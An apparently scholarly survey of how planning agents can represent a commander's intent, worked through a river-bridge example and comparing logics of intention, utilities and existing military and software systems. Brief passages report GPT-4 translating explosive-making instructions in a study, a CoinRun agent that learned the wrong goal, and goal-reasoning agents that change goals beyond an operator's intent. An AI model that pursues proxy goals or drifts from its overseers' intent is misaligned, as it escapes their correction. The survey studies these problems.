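The penalties don't help at all in the case of the empty town. The column can still drive in by noon, so a company that takes the bridge satisfies both preferences and the total penalty is zero. The designer has changed the goal from taking the bridge to getting the column into town, but that was also only a means, so the stated purpose can diverge from the reason for it just as the end state diverged from the purpose.

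### Objections to using a utility

The commander's sentence gives no weights, so whoever supplies *g* and *p* is adding to the order. Once a staff officer's guess is in the planner, it may be mistaken for the commander's wishes. *Development of a Structured Approach for Establishing Mission Engineering Requirements* (2026) shows how much there is to add. It builds a mission utility from the broad aims of an operation. Because those aims are too abstract to calculate with, analysts choose measurable attributes for each one, then draw a utility curve and set a weight for every attribute.

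A defender can reply that the decision may need only a rough answer. An analyst could ask the commander how likely the column's arrival would have to be to justify giving up a guaranteed hold on North Bridge, if the column otherwise had no chance of arriving. Keeping the bridge has an expected loss of *p*. Giving it up for a probability *x* of the column arriving has an expected loss of *g* + (1 − *x*)*p*. The two are equal when *x* = *g*/*p*, so a commander who answers "one chance in three" has a *p* of 3*g*. Split is the best plan for any answer between one in five and certainty. Confirming only that the purpose matters more than the end state is enough to rule out North.

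That reply covers the weights but not the probabilities. A goal condition about the bridge requires a model of the bridge and the ways to reach it. The penalties also require an estimate of whether trucks the company doesn't command will get along a road it hasn't seen. If the estimate of 0.5 for North should have been 0.9, North would have the lower expected penalty on both counts, and adjusting *g* and *p* could not reveal the error.

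Another objection is that a utility allows any instruction to be overridden. Suppose the commander forbids the company to shell the village while civilians are in it, and the designer writes this as a large penalty. The company will still shell the village if the gain from doing so exceeds the penalty. Gerevini and Long acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee a condition priority through weights, because its weight must exceed the largest total penalty the rest of the plan could incur, which the designer may not know. If plan length is the only other thing penalized, they suggest replacing the time taken, *t*, with 1 − 1/*t*. This grows with *t* but never reaches 1, so a penalty of 1 for a violation always outweighs it.

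The usual reply is to keep such instructions out of the sum. PDDL3 has hard constraints alongside its preferences, so a designer can forbid the shelling outright and use penalties only for things the commander would trade. A strict order of priority also avoids weights. *U-Define* (2026) applies the same division to planning with language models, using formal verification to enforce the hard constraints and leaving softer preferences to the model. Hard constraints work well when results are certain. But if artillery aimed at the far bank has one chance in a thousand of hitting the village, a ban on any risk would stop the company from firing at all. Somebody has to decide what chance of hitting the village is acceptable, so the instruction still needs a number.

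The most awkward objection, which the empty town suggests, is that writing down the purpose may only move the problem. Scoring the number of people who receive supplies instead of the column's arrival would solve this case. But supplies might reach people who needed evacuation more, and the designer would have to revise the utility again.

Wellman and Doyle's account offers a partial answer. Anyone who calls the trip to the empty town a mistake is comparing it with a better outcome, and that comparison is already a preference. Wellman and Doyle proposed preferences as the standard for checking whether a designer has chosen a planner's goals well. This is a good defence of utility as a way to criticise an order, but it helps the company at 0300 less, because the company can use only the preferences that somebody has written down.

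### Asking a commander and showing a commander plans

Much recent research has tried to learn people's preferences without making them write a utility function. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, distinguish methods by when the person gives their judgement. The decision maker can give weights beforehand, choose from a set of finished solutions afterwards, or alternate with the computer until one solution is left.

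Akay and colleagues are mainly interested in simulations that run too many scenarios for a person to judge each one. They calculate the weight of each measure from the simulation results, on the principle that a measure that hardly varies carries little information. If casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should count for less. This seems a poor way to recover a purpose. A plan that always loses fifty soldiers and one that always loses five both show no variation across scenarios, but a commander would care a great deal about the difference. Akay and colleagues do assume that the commander has already approved the measures and their ranges, and they leave the final choice of plan to the commander.

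The person can also keep the weights private while the planner explains which goals are incompatible. The system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) finds the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, and the smallest sets that the user could drop to make the rest achievable. In a study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon with 19 goals, each with a value that the planner could not see. Half the participants could ask a language model questions in their own words, and the others chose from fixed questions and got answers from templates. The average scores were 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27, respectively, with no significant difference. Only 19 people found the best plan, even though everyone knew the exact value of every goal. Commanders who have never put numbers on their goals might find it harder, although they would have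 more practice at planning.

People may also not know what they would accept until they see it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* with 88 travel requests from simulated users. Each user would accept a trade-off that the request excluded, such as a lower-rated restaurant with much cheaper meals, and each had one deal-breaker that nothing could offset. An agent could use ten units of the user's attention to ask questions or show plans, and then revised the request for a separate planner.

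Given the original request, the planner delivered an acceptable plan 12 percent of the time. This rose to 22 percent when an agent first only asked users about their preferences, and to 35 percent when the same agent instead showed them plans from outside the request, one at a time. It reached 55 percent when the researchers wrote the correct trade-off into the request themselves. Showing plans was clearly better than only asking, but not clearly better than letting the agent choose its own approach, which led to acceptable plans 31 to 36 percent of the time with the same model. The users were simulated, but when 20 people judged twelve of the choices, most agreed with the simulation on eleven and they split evenly on the other.

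Zhang and colleagues wrote these trade-offs as formulas, without weights. A plan may break a condition if it satisfies a looser version and compensates in another way. In their example, a restaurant must have a rating of at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals average under $30. A river commander could write that the company must hold North Bridge, or any bridge with an open road to the town. That formula would permit the plan South and would be about as easy to check at 0600 as the original end state. It would also permit holding North Bridge with a ruined road behind it, unless the commander required an open road in both alternatives.

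Other methods do estimate weights, but from choices between concrete alternatives. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) describes a program that offers the decision maker two solutions and adjusts its weights after each choice before selecting another pair. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) presents a method for learning rankings of goals that extend over time. These rankings can leave two goals incomparable, which may be more accurate than assigning a ratio if the commander has never had to choose between them.

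The three midnight plans would make a reasonable first set of alternatives. If the figures are right and the two penalties add up, a commander who picks Split has shown that *p* lies between *g* and 5*g*. The company doesn't need a utility for that decision, because the commander has just made it. The weights become useful later, when the company has to choose without asking, and only if the commander would still weigh the penalties the same way. The 2025 method for learning weights assumes that people use the same weights in every problem. But a commander who would risk the bridge for a column of food at midnight might not risk it for the same column at dawn, after learning that the town has enough to eat until the following week.

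## Purpose as the reason that keeps a goal in force

A commander who learns that the town has enough food has one less reason to hurry the column. A designer can record that reason as the goal's purpose instead of converting it into a penalty. The agent then uses the purpose only to decide whether the end state is still worth pursuing, not to rank outcomes.

The logic for this comes from research on intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are partial plans to which a person is committed, and that they play a role that beliefs and desires do not. A company that reconsidered its plan at every rumour about South Bridge might never get up the north road, but without ever reconsidering, it would storm the bridge even when the town was empty. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) tried to balance commitment and reconsideration by specifying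 when an agent can drop a goal.

### Persistent and relativised goals

Their basic construct is the persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, define it as follows for an agent *x* and a condition *p*:

```
(PGOAL x p) =
    (BEL x ¬p)
  ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)
  ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)]
           (GOAL x ◇p))
```

Here ◇*p* means *p* is true now or later, and □¬*p* means *p* is false from now on. The agent believes *p* is false, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes *p* is true or never will be. Levesque and colleagues call such an agent "fanatically" committed.

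Let *p* be the end state of the river order, including the time. The company keeps trying to bring about *p* until it believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed. This happens just after 0600 at the latest. The company would keep trying even if the road beyond the bridge were ruined or the town were empty, because it could still hold the bridge.

A relativised goal has one more way out, a condition *q*:

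```
(PGOAL x p q) =
    (BEL x ¬p)
  ∧ (GOAL x ◇p)
  ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)]
           (GOAL x ◇p))
```

Levesque and colleagues describe *q* as "simply a reason" the agent may have for keeping the goal. If *q* is "the town needs relief", a company that learns the town is empty can stop attacking North Bridge.

The company doesn't have to stop, though. Under the formula, the agent may either keep or drop the goal once it believes that *q* is false. (It must drop a goal it believes is impossible, because in this logic an agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs.) A designer who wants the company to stop has to add a rule requiring it.

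To drop the goal, the agent must also believe that *q* is false, rather than merely doubt it. With only the unconfirmed midnight reports of a damaged road, the company neither believes nor disbelieves that holding the bridge will help, so it has to keep attacking. The designer could instead let the goal lapse as soon as the agent stops believing *q*, but then the company might abandon a plan that gives the column an even chance, with no other plan to replace it. Both rules are weaker in this respect than a utility function, which can weigh such probabilities.

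### Commitment strategies

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat the same problem as a choice between strategies. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. They make intention a separate attitude, whereas Cohen and Levesque build it out of beliefs and goals. They also let time branch into different futures. A result is "optional" if it happens on at least one branch and "inevitable" if it happens on all of them.

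An agent that intends φ keeps the intention until a stopping condition is met, and the strategies differ only in that condition:

| Strategy | Stopping condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | The agent believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | It has succeeded, or no longer believes success is an option |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | It has succeeded, or success is no longer among its goals |

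Rao and Georgeff match the fanatical agent to the single-minded strategy and the relativised agent to the open-minded one, provided in both cases that the agent's beliefs are true. The match is inexact when the agent is unsure whether it can succeed. A single-minded company that cannot tell whether North Bridge can be taken no longer believes that success is an option, so it may give up. Cohen and Levesque's fanatical company has to be convinced that the attack is hopeless before it gives up.

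They also describe a mixed agent, which is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Such a company would turn back if it heard that the town was empty, but it would ignore South Bridge because it has already settled on North Bridge as its way of helping. Ignoring South Bridge is wrong in the case as stipulated, but the same policy may be sensible for troops halfway through a night attack, when the harm from changing direction could outweigh the benefit of the better bridge.

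### How to word the reason

To use the commander's purpose, that a relief column reaches the town by noon, as the reason for a goal, a designer has to turn it into a statement that the agent can come to disbelieve. Small changes in the wording change what the agent does.

| Stated reason for holding North Bridge | South Bridge is open | Road is ruined | Town is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town needs relief | Keeps the goal | Keeps the goal | May drop it |
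| Holding North Bridge will help the column reach the town | Keeps the goal | May drop it | Keeps the goal |
| Holding North Bridge will help the column relieve the town | Keeps the goal | May drop it | May drop it |
| The column cannot relieve the town without North Bridge | May drop it | Keeps the goal | Keeps the goal |

"The town needs relief" is only about the town, so it stays true when there is a crater in the road. The two versions with "help" depend on the bridge being useful to the column, so the crater makes them false. If the town is empty, only one of these two is true, because trucks can reach an empty town but cannot relieve it.

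In the South Bridge case, holding North Bridge would still help the column if the company managed it, so neither wording with "help" lets the company go south. The last wording does, because the column now has another way across. But that wording wrongly keeps the goal in force when the road is ruined, since a column that can't get through at all can't get through without North Bridge. A designer who wants all three cases right could join the last two wordings with "and", so that the agent may drop the goal once it believes either half is false.

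A reason can also lapse because the agent expects to succeed. Suppose the designer gives the reason as "the town is going to be left without help". A company confident of taking the bridge concludes that help will arrive, that the reason is false, and that it can go back to camp. Researchers call this the Little Nell problem. Rao and Georgeff's agents avoid it because they can also infer that they may fail if they stop acting as they intended. The wordings in the table avoid it too, because they concern what the bridge would do for the column, which doesn't depend on the company's confidence.

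In the remaining two cases, a reason attached to the end state isn't enough. North Bridge is still worth holding when the ridge no longer matters, so the company needs a separate reason for the ridge, such as the commander's note about hostile fire.

The village case is worse. Holding North Bridge would help the column until the company shells the village and rubble blocks the road. The reason for holding the bridge is then false, and the company may abandon the bridge it has just taken. The relativised goal lets the agent respond when its reason no longer holds, but nothing in the definition makes it choose a method that preserves that reason.

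### What to do after dropping the goal

Suppose the designer has found a wording that releases the company from attacking North Bridge when South Bridge opens. The definition still doesn't give the company anything to do next. It needs a further step to form the goal of holding South Bridge, and some goal-reasoning systems include such a step.

The usual way to write a subgoal only partly supplies that step. Levesque and colleagues make one goal relative to another, so the company would be committed to holding North Bridge for as long as it had the goal of getting the column through. If the company drops the bridge goal, it still has the goal of getting the column through, and a planner can look for another way to achieve it. But the opening of South Bridge doesn't make the company drop the bridge goal. The company still wants to get the column through, so it must keep attacking until it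 succeeds or believes it can't. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it would be better to let priorities change, so that an agent could drop a goal that conflicted with a more important one.

The company may also have stopped because of an error. If the patrol misread its map and the crater is on a different road, North Bridge is worth taking after all. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* describes agents that can readopt a goal they had dropped as impossible when they find they were mistaken. The company would also need to be able to readopt a goal it had dropped because it wrongly stopped believing the reason for it.

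Other people may also be relying on the goal. Levesque and colleagues describe a driver who is leading another driver home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way and speeds off, he has dropped an impossible goal but left the other driver baffled. They therefore require a team member to tell the others if he privately discovers that a shared goal has been achieved or is impossible. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, extend this duty to a member who discovers that the stated reason for the goal no longer holds. A company that left the ridge empty would then have to tell any neighbouring unit that shared the goal.

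This assumes that the message gets through. Levesque and colleagues suggest that *q* can cover the case where it doesn't, for example by including an expiry date. If the commitment were set to expire at noon, both sides would know it had ended then, even if the radio had failed.

### Singh's criticisms

The computer scientist Munindar Singh published the best-known criticisms of Cohen and Levesque's theory in 1992. Creel's master's thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005), describes three of them and proposes repairs.

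Cohen and Levesque prove that an agent's persistent goals will come true under certain conditions. They assume that no agent pursues a goal forever, so it must eventually drop a persistent goal, which it can do only if it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. If it never comes to believe the goal is impossible, it must come to believe the goal is achieved, and if its beliefs on the matter are always right, the goal has come true. Singh pointed out that this argument doesn't require the agent to do anything. If he adopted the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest, the theorem would imply that Kohl would eventually be there. Under the same conditions, a company that committed itself to holding North Bridge would be guaranteed to hold it eventually, even if it stayed in camp.

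*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a 2007 paper by Creel, Menzel and Ioerger with the same title as the thesis, makes the repair by assuming that agents don't put off acting forever. An agent that stays committed must at some point have a plan and believe it is carrying the plan out. Success then follows only if that belief is correct.

Singh also showed that, under the theory, an agent can't intend to repeat something it has just done. A persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal condition is false, but "I have done this" is true immediately after the action. Engineers who had just laid one plank on North Bridge could not intend to lay another. Creel and colleagues answer that an agent should intend an action for the sake of an expected outcome. Each plank closes a different part of the gap, so the engineers can intend to lay the next one. This amendment brings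 the theory closer to the Army's practice of giving each key task a purpose.

His remaining objection is that an agent can't pursue several intentions at once unless it knows beforehand how their steps will fit together. For example, the company would have to know whether it will clear the north road or take the ridge first. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, a commitment to bring something about without a complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent believes it is now carrying out a plan that will work.

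Rao and Georgeff raised a different objection, that in Cohen and Levesque's logic an agent has as a goal everything it believes to be inevitable. A patient who knows that dentistry always hurts therefore has the goal of being in pain. Cohen and Levesque answer that the patient is not committed to the pain, and Creel thinks this works in many cases but not all. On their account, a company that shells the village expecting to block the road isn't committed to blocking it and wouldn't fire again if one lane stayed clear, but a blocked road would still be a problem for the column.

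Another unsolved problem in Creel and colleagues' theory, and in Rao and Georgeff's logic, is that agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Given a report of a crater and enough facts about trucks, such an agent knows at once that North Bridge is useless to the column. A real program reaches that conclusion only if somebody has made it draw the inference, so a goal can have a well-worded reason attached that the program never checks.

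### Testing why an agent holds the bridge

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether a reason affects what an agent does. Under its basic definition, an agent that took action *a* intended an outcome *o* of that action if an alternative *a′* would have served the agent equally well had *a′* also been certain to produce *o*. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would not need the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

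Under this definition an agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. Applying the definition to the bridge alone therefore can't show whether an agent wants the bridge as an end in itself. Suppose the agent can either attack North Bridge or stay in camp. If the bridge were certain to be sound and in friendly hands at 0600, the agent would stay in camp whether it wanted the bridge as an end in itself or for the column.

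The informative test is to guarantee the column's arrival. An agent that wanted the bridge only for the column would then stay in camp. One that still attacks might want the bridge for its own sake or for a further reason, such as using it the next day, so the attack shows only that the column was not a sufficient reason by itself. Ward and colleagues allow for further reasons by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative as good as attacking.

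The test also shows when a reason is badly worded. An agent whose reason is "the town needs relief" would keep attacking North Bridge even if someone else had already opened a safe route for the column, because the town still needs relief until the trucks arrive. Ward and colleagues' test would then not count the column's arrival as something the agent intended. The result is similar, without any intervention, when the agent knows the ruined road is impassable and attacks anyway. An agent can't intend an outcome that it believes it cannot affect, so this one must be pursuing something else.

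Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did not head for the end when the coin was right in front of it. Similarly, an agent trained only on river crossings with open roads beyond them could learn to hold bridges regardless of whether the road beyond is open. This failure would not show up in its record until someone sent it to a bridge with a crater in the road beyond.

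For this kind of agent, the test has an advantage over the logics of Cohen and Levesque or Rao and Georgeff because an observer can apply it without knowing how the agent represents its goals. However, it is hard to change one fact and nothing else. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues think the extra sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm. A message that the column has already crossed the river would have a similar flaw as a test, because it also tells the agent that a crossing is open, and the agent might call off its attack on North Bridge for that reason alone.

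## How existing systems have stored the three parts

Several groups have designed systems to take in a commander's intent, or something like it, and act on it. Such a system can store a statement of purpose without reasoning with it. For example, a program might display "the column reaches the town by noon" on an officer's screen but make the same choices if that line were blank. South Bridge is a convenient test for this, because a system has no reason to go there unless it can weigh the end state against something else.

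Hieb and Schade (2007) found no well-established method of modelling command intent. They wanted orders that a computer could process automatically but that still conveyed the commander's goals. In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) reported that people still had to program the intent by hand before a planning aid could judge how well a course of action served it.

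### The harbour and the airport

Battle Management Language is a formal language for sending orders to troops, simulated forces and robots, and for receiving their reports. The Operations Intent and Effects Model adds commander's intent to it. *Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism* (Gustavsson, Heib and colleagues, 2009) offered the model as a contribution to two standards for military simulation.

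*An Operational Decision Support Model using BML* (Gustavsson, 2009) took the contents of the intent from the U.S. Army's field manual, which listed an expanded purpose, key tasks and an end state. In the paper's model, a decision maker perceives the initial state and forms an intent, which describes the end state. Actions cause effects, and effects produce the end state. The order describes the actions, the effects or both.

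Gustavsson's example is an operation around the Swedish port of Oxelösund and the nearby Skavsta airport. The end state requires a working harbour that friendly ships can use without risk, a working airport that direct fire, missiles and mortars cannot affect, and at least one open supply route between the two. He then rewrote the airport condition for a machine as three statements that must hold from a given time: the airport is operational, the aircraft there are operational, and there is no report of mortar fire at the airport.

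The translation lost part of the English condition, which is that mortars *cannot* affect the airport. The formal condition is only that nobody reports mortar fire there, so it is satisfied even when a mortar crew is within range but holding its fire. A river order translated in the same way would count North Bridge as safe at 0600 if the enemy's guns were quiet at that time.

The expanded purpose and the key tasks have named slots next to the end state, but Gustavsson wrote nothing formal in them. The closest the machine gets to a purpose is a "why" attached to each action. For the goal of suppressing mortar fire, he gave illustrative chances of success for different actions against the enemy company:

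| Action | Mechanised infantry company | Two Gripen fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

A program that only maximised the chance of success would send the fighters to destroy the company. But Gustavsson added a fourth part to the intent, "expressives", which records the commander's style, such as willingness to take risks or use force. If the commander prefers low violence, disrupting and diverting rank above destroying, and the best remaining choice is to disrupt the enemy with infantry, which has a 60 percent chance of success.

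Expressives are preferences about how the commander likes to fight, not about what the operation is for. A low-violence setting might well stop the company from shelling the village across North Bridge and so keep the column's road open, but only by luck. The "why" is also narrow. It explains the attack by the need to suppress mortars, much as CADET's "attack to attrit" did, but doesn't explain why anyone wants the airport.

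If South Bridge opened, a program using this model would stay with North Bridge, because every formal statement of the end state would name North Bridge. An officer who read the purpose slot could switch to South Bridge. Gustavsson and Hieb present the model in *The Operations Intent and Effects Model* as a way to automate more of command and control. Gustavsson's 2009 presentation includes a scenario editor and connections to simulators, but no results on whether the formal intent improved plans.

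### An ontology, a logic and a utility in one project

Two computers that exchange a statement about an "operational" bridge also need to interpret the word in the same way. An ontology is a formal vocabulary meant to make this possible by defining kinds of things and the relations between them.

George Mason University's *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)* describes a project that would write commander's intent in an ontology, reason about it with logic, and compare ways of achieving it. The idea comes from computer networking, where an administrator can specify the service wanted and let software configure the equipment. The ontology would comply with the Basic Formal Ontology and the Common Core Ontology. Gambini (2024) reported that data chiefs from the U.S. Defense Department and the intelligence community had agreed in February 2024 to adopt both as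 their baseline standards. Complying with them should make the intent easier for other military systems to read.

The reasoning combines first-order logic, which can make statements about all or some of the things in the ontology, with Allen's interval algebra, which defines thirteen possible relations between two periods of time, such as one preceding, overlapping or falling within the other. In the river example, the end state covers only the moment of 0600. With intervals, the commander could require the column's crossing to fall within the period when the company holds the bridge. The algebra doesn't represent lengths of time, so on its own it couldn't express a rule that the company must hold the bridge for six hours.

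To compare the options, the project uses multi-attribute utility theory, which scores each option on several attributes and combines the scores. The system could choose South Bridge if one attribute were the column's arrival, but not if all of them concerned the company's hold on North Bridge. George Mason University's description doesn't specify the attributes or whether the ontology keeps purpose separate from end state, and it includes no test results. The design could give a machine all three parts in forms it can calculate with, depending on how the attributes and ontology are defined.

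### The Army Research Laboratory's seven types of intent

It is also worth asking what soldiers would expect of a robot that was supposed to understand intent. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, reviewed the research for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and consulted practitioners. He did not build or test a robot. His result was a scale of seven types of behaviour, roughly in order of how much the robot has to work out for itself:

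1. It follows a basic command, such as going to a waypoint.
2. It resolves an ambiguous reference, such as "behind the parked car".
3. It meets a condition on how to do the task, such as staying undetected.
4. It turns a broader assignment, such as finding threats in an area, into specific actions.
5. It changes its task when the situation changes.
6. It takes instructions from several people and gives each of them relevant information.
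7. It works on a mission without regular human input.

Holder thought that only the fourth type and above test intent, because the earlier ones leave the robot little to decide. For the fifth, a robot needs to know the planned end state, the stages of the mission and which tasks take priority. It might also recognise signs that the whole idea of the mission has failed. One of Holder's examples is that the hostages aren't there, which is much like the empty town. A robot that knew only which building to enter would have no reason to treat their absence as important.

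Holder doesn't clearly separate purpose from end state. His list of what to give a robot includes the "task and purpose", which he explains as "goal/endstate", though he adds that knowing more of the reason behind an assignment would help the robot adapt. For the seventh type, the closest to mission command, he asks for tasking similar to commander's intent and lists goals, end state and mission tasks. A robot given only those three could choose its own tasks at the river, but it would probably choose them all for the sake of North Bridge.

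His review also adds detail to Rolls's account of Shattuck's experiment. The battalion commanders accepted six more responses as matching their intent, though the match was poor. How long the officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some of them disagreed about what words such as "delay" meant, a problem that a shared ontology might reduce.

A 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues, which Holder describes, is more encouraging. They compared intent statements that prescribed courses of action with statements that gave priorities for choosing between courses, such as how much risk or cost to accept. People interpreted the priorities more consistently and adapted better with them. This is some evidence for writing intent as a preference, although the participants were people, who could fill in what the priorities left out. Holder expected robots to make little use of such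 unstated knowledge in the near future, so somebody would have to write more of it down. He warned that this preparation could create more work for the operator than the robot saved.

### Weights that an operator can change

*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), a later report from the same laboratory, describes systems in which most of the purpose stays in the operator's head. The software agents show the operator their plan, the reasoning behind it, and its predicted outcomes with their likelihoods. The operator can then change the weights the agents use to compare plans, or replace the plan.

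In their example, an agent has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule and the need for surveillance becomes more urgent. The operator can give timeliness more weight and let the agent plan again, or propose sending a drone and ask the agent to assess the consequences. The agent reasons with the weights and doesn't need to know the operator's reason for changing them.

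An operator looking at the three midnight plans on the screen could increase the weight on the column's arrival until the agent stopped recommending North. This works only if the agent already predicts the column's arrival and the operator can still be reached at 0200.

Barnes and colleagues report that earlier studies tested this kind of display on base defence, infantry support and convoy route planning. Operators who saw more of the agent's reasoning were better at accepting its good suggestions and rejecting its bad ones. Their trust in the agent stayed the same or rose, even when the display showed the agent's mistakes. But each decision was separate, so the studies didn't test whether an operator could keep an agent's weights in line with the purpose over a long, changing mission.

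### Agents that change their own goals

Relativised goals let an agent drop a goal but gave it no way to form the next one. Goal reasoning includes that step. In *Goal Reasoning*, a survey mostly of his own group's work, Aha (2018) uses the term for agents that continually consider which goals to pursue and may change them. Such agents suit missions in which the operator is sometimes out of contact and nobody can list in advance the right goal for every situation.

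In the simplest version, a planner produces a plan and a prediction of what the agent should observe after each action. When an observation doesn't match the prediction, the agent looks for an explanation and may form a new goal. It then decides which of its goals to pursue next. How the agent responds to a mismatch depends on how the designer wrote the goal-forming step.

Aha's group put such an agent on a small underwater vehicle with orders to survey an area and return. A simulated surface vessel made engine noise in some trials and also sent sonar pings in others. The vehicle's rules treated pings as a sign that the vessel was hostile, so it retreated to a safe point until they stopped and then finished the survey. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle stored only a high-priority rule for avoiding hostile vessels, without the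 designers' reason for it.

To go to South Bridge, an agent of this kind would need a rule such as "if a bridge is strong enough and unguarded, hold it". That rule doesn't account for the road to the town, and neither does a goal condition that any bridge would satisfy.

The group's air-combat agent has something closer to a purpose. It controls drones that fly alongside a human pilot and has several "desires", such as staying safe or disrupting the enemy's movements. Each desire is a function that scores the current situation from 0 to 1 and has its own weight. A goal is a set of preferred scores. The agent reconsiders its goal when, for example, an enemy flanks it, its predictions fail, or a better target appears. The last trigger, which Aha calls an "opportunistic target", is the closest match in these systems to an open South Bridge.

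The agent won 165 of 200 simulated four-against-four battles against a program designed with the help of former fighter pilots, and lost five. The rest ran out of time. Against a version of itself with simpler components throughout, it won 127 and lost 50. That comparison is probably a better guide to what its reasoning added. The agent changed goals about five times as often as a version that noticed only incoming missiles. The tests don't isolate the value of changing goals, because the agent's more complex components also improved its predictions and plans. An agent built this way would go to South Bridge if it had a desire for the column to get through and that desire had enough weight.

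No separate statement of purpose limits these changes of goal. The air-combat agent's mission briefing limits its plans, for example by setting a maximum attack speed. Aha's disaster-relief system goes further by guaranteeing that individual vehicles' controllers satisfy a formal specification. Neither system checks that a new goal serves the old one's purpose. Aha says that most goal-reasoning agents depart from an operator's commands only when the operator is unavailable, and then only within the operator's intent. He also calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and says that keeping it consistent with command intent is an open problem.

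The Autonomous Squad Member, a planned robot to accompany soldiers on patrol, bases its priorities on what the people around it say and do. Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues (2015), in *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member*, designed it to interpret overheard speech, infer what its teammates are doing, and compare their actions with a library of known plans to work out their goals. In their one scripted scenario, a soldier calls "Man down" during a reconnaissance mission. The program doesn't immediately detect the change in the squad's goals. After it infers that a soldier has taken a defensive position, it correctly concludes that two members of the squad have stopped investigating a route and are responding to a sniper.

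The robot couldn't yet act on this conclusion because its own goal was fixed. Gillespie and colleagues planned to have it choose a goal based on those of its teammates, using an expert's criteria, and to run a formal study later. The finished robot might then turn south if the soldiers at the river did. But if they all kept attacking North Bridge out of habit, it would have no statement of intent from which it could tell that they were wrong.

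### Intent records for software agents

Recent proposals for office and personal software face the same problem, since one agent may pass work to another that has never dealt with the person who requested it. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that each request begin with an intent record containing a goal, constraints, authority, policies, context, success criteria and time requirements. Nobody may alter the original record, but agents can revise their interpretation or plan if they save the revision as a new version.

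In one example, a support employee wants an agent to summarise a customer incident and recommend what to do next. The constraints keep the data confidential and in one region. The success criteria, which serve as the end state, require a structured summary, cited evidence and a confidence of at least 0.90. The steps of the plan resemble key tasks, but they are in a separate record that agents can revise, so agents need not follow a step that has become useless, as they would with a hard key task. The record that holds the criteria has no field for why the employee wants the summary. The agent could satisfy every criterion even if the customer's problem had disappeared before the agent started.

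A fixed record prevents an agent from quietly rewriting its own orders, which is a danger with agents that choose their goals. But someone else then has to correct an order that no longer makes sense. Sharma and Shah let ambiguity trigger a request for clarification or a human review. The open South Bridge might not trigger either, since "the company holds North Bridge" is clear.

Their rules for delegation partly solve this problem. Each delegated task includes the identifier of the original intent, much as an Army order includes the intent of the commander two levels up. If relieving the town were the original intent and seizing North Bridge a delegated task, the company could look up the purpose. It would still need permission to act on it, because each delegation also lists the allowed actions and can't exceed the authority of the delegation above it. Sharma and Shah include the identifier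 mainly so that people can trace who authorised what. They leave to future work a formal test of whether a plan remains faithful to its original objective, and they report no large-scale evaluation.

Sifakis's framework would give an agent more freedom, since different sets of goals can achieve the same mission and goals can change while the mission stays the same. An officer would think about South Bridge the same way. But the mission is itself a set of goals, so the agent can judge a replacement only if that set already includes a broader goal than the bridge, such as getting the column to the town.

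*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper about assistants that stay with a person all day, is mainly about authority. The agent acts under a standing mandate that the person can revoke, and it has to decide whether to act, ask, wait or do nothing. For example, a serious warning from work would normally take priority over family messages about a school event, but not if the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital. Asking and waiting are useful options for a company that can radio headquarters about South Bridge while it prepares to move. The mandate covers what the agent may do for the person, but the agent still needs commitments that explain what the person wants.

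### The designs compared

The last column of the table assumes that a designer has adapted each system to the river order and included both bridges in its model.

| Design | What the machine reasons with | What it stores only or lacks | Tests | Open South Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations Intent and Effects Model | End state, effects, commander's style | Empty slots for purpose and key tasks | No results | Stays with North Bridge |
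| George Mason project | Logic, time intervals and utility (planned) | Role of purpose unspecified | No results | Goes south if the utility counts the column |
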